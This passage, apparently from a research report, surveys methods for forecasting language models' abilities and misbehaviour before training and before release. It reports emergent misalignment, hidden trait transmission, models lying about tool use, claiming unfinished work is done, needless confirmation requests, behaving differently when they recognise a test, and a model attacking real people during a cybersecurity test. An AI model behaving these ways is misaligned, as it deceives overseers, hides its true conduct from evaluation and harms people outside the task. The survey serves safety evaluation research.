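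This partly fits the goblin case. OpenAI knew in November 2025 that its models were mentioning goblins more often, but it found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training. Searching the rewards earlier might have kept the habit out of that model. Before GPT-5.1, the signs were much weaker. Staff could have compared how often the old and new models used every word, without having to think of goblins first. But many words become more or less common between versions for good reasons. If a rare word went from 4 to 11 mentions in 100,000 answers, that 175% increase would still be easy to overlook in a long list.

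The warning signs for Tülu 3 were in its training data. A careful reviewer might have noticed that a set of questions about false inventions needed some true ones for balance, but would have been much less likely to pick out the word "elucidate". Murray and colleagues sorted the features of the training requests into 25,000 groups, any of which could in principle have become linked to some unwanted behaviour. Checking them all before training, and guessing which ones the model would learn from, takes far more work than looking for the cause of a known failure. A search program like SURF can find many such failures after training and before release, so a developer who doesn't run one has less excuse for missing them.

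Emergent misalignment is the hardest case for the sceptic. The eight questions that revealed it took little effort to ask, but before 2025 few people had a reason to ask a model trained on code how it would rule the world. Developers now have a published warning, and one who fine-tunes a model today and tests only its coding has ignored it. Whether a court would blame a company for missing such a habit is a separate question.

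Even a developer who knows about emergent misalignment can miss it. Evans described a model trained on recipes that were normal except for those with fish or seafood, which included something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model sensibly suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. Similarly, several of the usual remedies for emergent misalignment remove the misconduct from ordinary tests but leave it in contexts that resemble the original bad data.

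The sceptic is mostly right about what developers could have found before release, but much less right about what they could have forecast before training.

### Forecasting the next case

If researchers now understand these habits, they should be able to read a dataset and predict what training on it will do. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. For each combination, a forecaster estimated the probability that training would make the failure significantly more common. The researchers compared these forecasts with the trained models' results on multiple-choice tests.

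Leading AI models did badly when they only read a sample of the data and gave a probability. On cases where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time, which is about chance. Models that forecast the effect of training on themselves did worse than chance.

The researchers' own system did better. An AI auditor searches the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly the data push a model towards misconduct. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in other training runs and how often the model showed it beforehand. The system was right in 69.7% of the balanced cases, even though the models were stronger and the datasets were new to it. The breadth rating contributed most to its accuracy. Chen and colleagues included that rating because of what researchers had learned from emergent misalignment,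 so an explanation found after the event improved forecasts of later cases.

The system is still a weak basis for decisions. In the full test set, the failure became more common in only about 22% of cases. If the system's errors were spread evenly across both kinds of case, then out of 1,000 cases it would correctly flag about 153, miss 67 and raise about 236 false alarms. A developer could use it to choose which datasets to examine more closely, but not to declare one safe.

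Reading the data can also fail to reveal a problem, because the data may contain nothing suspicious. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a misaligned model can pass its misalignment to another model through sequences of numbers, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Evans says this works best when both models derive from the same original model, which suggests that the signal doesn't lie in any meaning a reader could find.

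Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to get around this by running the training data through the model before training it on that data, and averaging its internal activity. They then multiplied that average by a chosen number and added it to the model's activity while it answered questions about its favourite animal, leader or place. Neither a keyword search nor a language model that read the data found any reference to the preferences the data would produce. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, named each favourite.

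| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but was far too low, and the forecast for New York had the wrong direction. These figures also overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of multipliers and reported the one with the best result. A developer who had not yet trained the model would not know which multiplier to choose.

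Neither method would have helped OpenAI predict the goblin metaphors. Chen and colleagues studied training on worked examples, while the goblin metaphors began with a reward in reinforcement learning. Both teams also started from a list of behaviours to forecast, and nobody would have listed creature metaphors. A developer who rewards playful writing can now reasonably expect some verbal tic, but still has to train the model and read what it writes to find out which one.

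## Forecasting abilities before a model is trained

Developers can forecast quite accurately how well a planned model will predict text, but they have more trouble working out from that forecast what the model will be able to do.

### Scaling laws

Developers forecast the model's loss. For a single token, the loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is 50% and 0.11 if p is 90%. Developers average this over a large sample of text.

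Around 2020, researchers found that a language model's average loss falls along a regular curve as developers spend more computing power, or "compute", on training. They call such a curve a scaling law, and a common form is

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, a is positive, and b is negative. The loss can never fall below c, because no model could predict every next word. Developers train several small models, find the values of a, b and c that best fit the results, and use them to calculate the loss for a much larger C.

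Loss falls steadily but slowly as compute grows. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys earlier work and finds that b is about −0.05 in nearly all studies that leave out c. At that value, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and a thousand times as much lowers it by 29%.

Developers also have to divide the compute between a larger model and more training text. A second formula separates the two:

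L = c + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that developers fit to their results. If they increase only N, the term with D stays the same and limits the gain.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known forecast of this kind. The company trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, each with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It measured their losses on internal code that was not in the training data, and fitted the first formula to those losses. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

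OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs on a test called HumanEval, using results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its forecasts before training finished. Most of the forecasts were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Leaving out the hardest problems matters because nobody can fit a curve to the results of small models that never solve a problem.

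Even a forecast of the loss can go wrong if the developers train the small models badly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used models with 4 to 34 million weights to forecast the loss of one with 268 million. The researchers varied the training settings, such as how far each step adjusts the weights, and kept the best results at each size. When they tried only four combinations of settings per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. Two influential early studies also disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and data, and developers who followed the first trained their models on too little text.

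Developers still use this method. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion weights, that the developers used to test each proposed change before training a far larger model. They had to limit the small models' data as well, because the large model would see some of its text more than once, and small models trained only on fresh text would not have shown the effect of that repetition.

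Forecasts can also use the start of the training run itself. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how well AI models and other forecasting methods could predict the rest of 682 real training runs from the first 20% of each. On the loss curves of pre-training and fine-tuning, the best forecaster's typical error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value. On rewards in reinforcement learning, it was more than half. So reinforcement learning, the stage of training that shapes a model's conduct, is harder to forecast, even when part of the run is visible. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

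### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out that a model's average loss can be predictable while its specific abilities are not. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

Their clearest example is adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Developers could not have foreseen this from the loss, because sums are a tiny part of ordinary text. If sums make up one token in 100,000, a model can go from failing at nearly all of them to solving most of them with almost no effect on its average loss.

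*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a typical graph, the score stays close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply.

One of their cases shows how a flat line can mislead experts. In a test called Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance in the standard version of the test. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training goal might be the cause, and proposed training a different type of model. But Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, later beat chance with 540 billion weights and several times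 as much compute.

Trends can also reverse. On one task about judging past decisions, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 did far better than any of them. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the errors are independent. If the answer counts only when every step is right, then

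probability of a correct answer = p^L

The table shows the results for an answer with 20 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The number of correct steps rises gently from 16 to 19.8, while the share of fully correct answers rises from almost zero to more than four in five. A small test makes the jump look even larger. A model with 80% accuracy per step would more likely than not score zero on a 50-question test and seem to lack the ability.

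The researchers tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full marks or none for a multiple-choice answer.

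This is strong evidence that scoring creates many of the jumps. It doesn't show that all of them are illusions, and Schaeffer and his co-authors say they don't claim that.

### What the scoring argument leaves open

Users often need the whole answer to be right. If one line of a 20-line program is wrong, the program may not run at all, and the 19 correct lines are of little use. For that user, the rise from 12% to 82% is a real and sudden change in what the model can do, even though the scoring argument suggests that developers might have predicted it.

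To predict it, developers would also need a very accurate forecast for each step. If they expect 95% accuracy per step and the true figure is 97%, 54% of 20-step answers will be correct instead of 36%. On a 100-step task, raising accuracy per step from 98% to 99% raises the success rate from 13% to 37%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which the researchers acknowledge isn't true in practice. A model that corrects its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose first mistake leads to others may get many more steps wrong.

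The argument also does not explain why accuracy per step improves when it does. Wei and colleagues had already considered strict scoring as a partial explanation. They found that small models were improving in ways the usual scores hid, but that this did not let anyone predict the model size at which those scores would rise.

Some jumps remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two broad exams started to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers scored the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct choices. Knowing that level in advance would help developers forecast, but they can usually find it only by training a model that passes it. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a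 retrieval task that a model cannot solve at all without a minimum number of layers, so no change of scoring would reveal gradual progress towards a full solution. In the 2025 experiments with random seeds, Zhao and colleagues still found separate clusters of success and failure at addition when they used a continuous score.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some, but not all, reported jumps in ability. That seems right. A developer who sees no improvement should first try a finer score and a larger test, but a later jump may still surprise them.

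### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A later study with the same lead author found that a continuous score doesn't always make forecasting easy. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the multiple-choice test scores of five model families from raw probabilities to final marks.

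Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong option 5%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 20% and 25%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, as the scaling law predicts, but it now chooses the wrong option. To forecast the score, a developer has to predict both probabilities, and scaling laws cover only the first.

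For about 90% of the questions in one science set, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers measured the right answer's probability relative to the other options. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore it.

### Forecasting test scores from small runs

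In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study improved along a simple curve as the loss fell. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed this pattern. On the other 28, scores got worse as models grew, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

Small differences between experiments could change the pattern. On a test of common sense, scores went up and down in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used more answer options per question and differed in other details. A developer therefore can't assume that a curve published by someone else will hold for her own models.

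The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit a particular type of curve, so it doesn't mean that 61% of forecasts fail. Someone could still make a rough forecast for a noisy task or fit a different curve to a breakthrough. The researchers relied on other people's experiments and expected that better techniques might solve some of the problems.

Average scores over many tasks are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks, just as a season's average weather is easier to forecast than a single day's. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted that a larger model, whose results were not used to make the forecast, would score 0.3837 on a combined set of tasks. The model scored 0.3865.

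Researchers at Apple obtained good results for individual tests too. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and calculated accuracy directly from compute:

−log(accuracy) = k / C^s

The constants k and s differ from test to test. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the left side, for example, accuracy rises from 25% to 50%, then to 71% and 84%. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first adjusted the scores for guessing. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion weights, fitted the formula to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 tests was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

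That is precise enough for many decisions, but the forecast extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with a thousand in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast. The researchers also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing from the fit, because those results were too noisy. Like OpenAI, they could forecast an ability only after smaller models had started to show it.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) try to get around this limit in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the steps of a good solution. So they run an expert's written solution through the model and check, for instance, how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely ones. This measure can improve long before the model gets any answers right.

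They tested the method on a model with 7 billion weights, using the first 80,000 steps of its training to forecast its scores after 1.4 million steps. Across ten tests, the average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But the method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and on one of the others it was off by 6.9 points while the forecast from compute was almost exact. These forecasts cover a single training run that had already begun. The researchers have not shown that the same curves hold from one model size to another, or tried the method on agents that carry out long tasks.

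It worked well for the more modest task of choosing between sets of training data. The researchers used tiny models, which needed about a hundred-thousandth of the compute, to predict which of two datasets would produce the better model with a billion weights, and they were right more than 85% of the time. Such comparisons are useful to a developer even without knowing what either model will score.

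Researchers disagree somewhat about how well loss predicts abilities. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that average test scores followed a single curve as loss fell, regardless of model size or which of several methods the researchers used to get more training from their data. But when Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from different families, loss predicted the ranking poorly (a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.81 for the researchers' own method). These findings are compatible because the 18 models differed in their training data and post-training. Lourie and colleagues accept that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their pre-training data is the same, but add that those abilities can be hard to predict.

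All these methods also need a test whose results they can forecast. Ganguli and colleagues note that an ability may go undiscovered until someone happens to give the model an input that calls for it. In their example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs.

### What a model can do and what it will do

An ability forecast estimates how well a model will do when it attempts a task, usually under test conditions designed to bring out its best performance. Conduct is what the model does in use, including how often it attempts something nobody wants. Two models can have the same abilities and behave very differently.

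GPT-4 gives some evidence of this. OpenAI tested the model before and after post-training, which used human ratings, and found that both versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pre-training. Post-training still changed how the model responded to users, as intended. A forecast of the exam scores from compute could therefore have been exactly right without indicating how often the finished model would refuse a request or flatter a user.

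Post-training can also change test scores, so compute predicts a finished product's scores less reliably than a pre-trained model's. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses this by estimating what score developers could attain with good post-training, given a certain amount of pre-training compute. The estimate is useful for planning, but it doesn't predict what a particular model will do in ordinary use.

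A model's abilities limit its behaviour. If it can't write a working command to delete a database, it won't delete one that way, however bad its judgement. Developers can therefore use ability forecasts to decide which dangers to prepare for. But these forecasts are not much help in predicting how often a model will misuse an ability it has. Before the PocketOS incident, anyone could have forecast that the next coding agent would be able to delete a storage volume, but they couldn't have worked out from that alone how often agents would do so against instructions. To estimate that rate, developers need to observe how the trained model behaves when it has the opportunity.

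## Forecasting behaviour before a model is released

Between the end of training and release, a developer can run the finished model as often as the budget allows, but it is hard to predict from those runs how often the model will misbehave in future conversations.

Most safety tests are a poor basis for forecasting such rates, because testers choose prompts likely to elicit bad behaviour. A model that writes disallowed sexual content in response to 5% of the hardest prompts will do so far less often for customers who mostly want help with emails and homework.

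### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which starts from ordinary conversations instead (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). A company about to replace an old model with a new one takes a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and removes information that could identify the customers. It cuts each conversation off just after one of the customer's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Another language model then checks the new replies for each kind of misbehaviour on a fixed list. If 30 replies in 100,000 contain harassment, the company forecasts that the released model will produce harassment at that rate. After the release, it checks a sample of real replies in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

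The researchers applied this to three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were mostly harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were misaligned conduct, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to be working in the background. The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for the excluded conversations.

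The researchers made their "forecasts" for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models were released. The test on GPT-5.4 was stricter. They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set, their main forecasts, on 20 April. They didn't look at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have adjusted the main forecasts to fit the results. However, those forecasts came too late to inform the decision in March to release the model.

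### Directions and rates

A developer may first want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI already had sets of difficult prompts for nine of the categories, so the researchers could compare the simulation with those prompts. Across the three releases, the actual rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

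Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the results could not show whether the rate would rise or fall. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall but which rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, which matter less to a release decision, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, little better than chance.

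The forecast rates were also fairly close to the actual ones. Over all 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation was 0.91 on a log scale, where forecasting 2 cases instead of 1 is as large an error as forecasting 200 instead of 100. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

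The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, and anyone who knows which ones are common will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption of no change, but it did not. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, according to the study's main score, which measures how much probability each forecast gave to the actual results. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

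| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, but the errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed it. The April forecasts at first seemed slightly better than assuming no change. The researchers then noticed that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were. They corrected this and another mistake that had also favoured their method.

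Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories in which GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation's forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's rate than GPT-5.2's rate was in eight of these, but in only three of the other nine categories. Focusing on the 11 favours the simulation, because they are the categories where assuming no change gave a bad forecast. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories these will be.

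Still, assuming no change gives developers no warning that a behaviour will become more common. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and it did. A developer could reasonably treat a large predicted rise as a reason to investigate, without relying on the exact figure.

### Two sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The habit first appeared in GPT-5.1, and it produced both the method's most encouraging result and its worst failure. When the researchers later simulated that release and had an AI system search the replies for new kinds of misconduct, the system found calculator hacking. Replaying old conversations can reveal a habit that appears in none of them, because the new model writes the replies. OpenAI could therefore have known about calculator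 hacking before the release, although one fairly common habit is limited evidence of what such a search would find next time.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7. Instead it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

A forecast like this can be wrong because customers' conversations have changed since the company took its sample, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real system. To separate the two, the researchers needed a third number, which they could get only after the release. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Then

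forecast / actual = (forecast / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / actual)

The first factor compares the same model in the same simulation on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of the changed conversations. The second compares the simulation with real use on conversations from the same period, so it measures the simulation's faults. Suppose the forecast is 5 cases, the replay of new conversations gives 10, and the actual number is 40. The changed conversations account for a factor of 2 and the simulation's faults for a factor of 4, so the forecast is 8 times too low, though in other cases the two errors can partly cancel.

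The largest errors for GPT-5.4 came mainly from faults in the simulation. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was running the model on different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's customers, and say they have since dealt with this. If so, later forecasts should be noticeably better, but the study doesn't test the revised simulation on a new release.

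Changes in users' conversations may be harder to deal with. The researchers found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation was probably data drift, though OpenAI also changed system prompts during those weeks. Replaying only the most recent conversations might help, but not much if a new model came with a new tool that customers used in ways not seen in earlier conversations.

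### Behaviour too rare for the tests

A replay also can't measure behaviour that is too rare to appear in it. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one answer out of 100,000. The chance that a developer sees no case in 10,000 tests is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

If customers then use the model a million times, they will encounter about ten cases. This can happen even if the developer tested carefully and reported the results honestly, and the model has not changed.

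The developer would need about 300,000 tests to be reasonably sure of seeing this behaviour once. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A disaster that happened once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million conversations.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each test by estimating the probability that a request would produce the behaviour, rather than only recording whether a single answer showed it. This probability can be measurably above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time. The researchers could often calculate it by adding up the log probabilities that the model assigned to each token of a particular harmful answer. Otherwise they sampled many answers to the same request.

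Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. The researchers found that these rise along a regular curve as the number of requests grows, much as loss falls along a scaling law:

−log(p_n) = k / n^s

Here p_n is the probability for the riskiest request expected among n, and k and s are constants fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests and never sees one succeed. The riskiest one in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, or 10^−6, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a chance of 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in requests. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst request among 100,000 would succeed about one time in 60.

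The researchers tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the true rate is one in 60, a forecast within that margin could be anywhere from one in six to one in 600. Even so, it can alert a developer to a serious problem when the model has refused all 900 test requests and there seems to be no cause for concern. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure people. Across a broader range of such tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ones.

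Most of these forecasts concerned one exact wording of a harmful answer, but a model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

Even a request that rarely works can be dangerous if people can repeat it. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of working, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

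The method assumes that the test requests are of the same kind as those the model receives in use. An attacker who learns from failed attempts and changes tactics breaks this assumption. The researchers checked extrapolations only up to a factor of a thousand, but a developer with a thousand test requests and a billion real ones would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

### Models that recognise a test

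All these forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. It may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. More testing doesn't solve this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but in only 0.1% of tasks that it thinks are tests. A developer who runs a million recognisable tests will get a precise estimate of 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate.

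Conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and classify each as real use or a test. It labelled 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

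A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for references to how someone might check or grade its work. They found such references in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in 62% of one set of tests for scheming and 76% of one set for cheating on tasks.

Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues, at least in chat. However, these comparisons differ from a real forecast because GPT-5.2 replayed conversations it had taken part in. In a forecast for a new model, the earlier replies come from another model, and a sufficiently perceptive model might notice that it didn't write them.

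Awareness of a test may also become harder to detect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that examines leading models before release. Its tests, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), indicate that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. If future models reason less legibly or leave out key steps, as Williams and colleagues warn they may, searching their written reasoning will miss some cases of test awareness.

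cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that looks beyond written reasoning and comes closer to the effect on behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and had another model judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, this was so in 43% of the records from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, nobody can correct a forecast for it.

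Models can behave worse when they suspect a test. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software that others rely on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. A model that wrongly believes nobody real is involved may do things in a test that it would never do for a customer, or may do them to a customer it mistakes for part of a test. The investigators recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

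### Asking the model

In the same investigation, Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This suggests that developers may not be able to reliably predict a model's conduct by asking it what it would do.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with nine existing evaluations and 12 models, three of them leading models counted twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when the user objected. They then asked the model to estimate those rates, and checked whether its estimates were higher for the subjects in which it abandoned correct answers more often.

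| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about capable AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The models' predictions were almost useless when they were given only a description. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give way in any subject. Predictions improved when the models saw the questions, but they were at least as accurate when the models answered about AI agents in general, so the models were probably drawing on general knowledge of AI systems rather than knowledge of themselves. Measurements of other models were a much better guide to a model's behaviour than its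 own predictions.

Larger and newer models were not measurably better at this in the experiment. Naming the model did change its answers. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. A model's assurance that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence, and biased in the model's favour.

Training can make a model's reports about itself more informative. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour, and the models became better at predicting the behaviour they had been trained on. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training.

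In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train a small removable addition to a model, leaving the model itself unchanged. While the model answers questions about itself, the addition is meant to keep active the internal pattern that distinguishes the model's fine-tuning data from ordinary text. They tested it on a model with 14 billion weights, in versions with seven different hidden habits, such as switching to French when a rare code appeared in the prompt. It revealed all seven, while an earlier method that had learned from other models missed some and confidently reported wrong ones instead. The reports could help a developer who has the weights and the fine-tuning data but doesn't know what to test for, though they include no estimate of how often customers will trigger a habit.

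### Predicting single answers

A developer may also want to know which requests a model will handle badly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposed separate statistical predictors for this, and researchers have since tried several kinds.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predict a model's success on a task from the task's demands. They defined 18 scales covering areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and features such as how unusual a question is. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The researchers then summarised the results of 15 models as ability levels on the same scales.

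In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the model to fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. A statistical predictor that used the demand ratings forecast success on individual questions better than predictors that worked directly from the questions' text, especially on tasks unlike those it had learned from.

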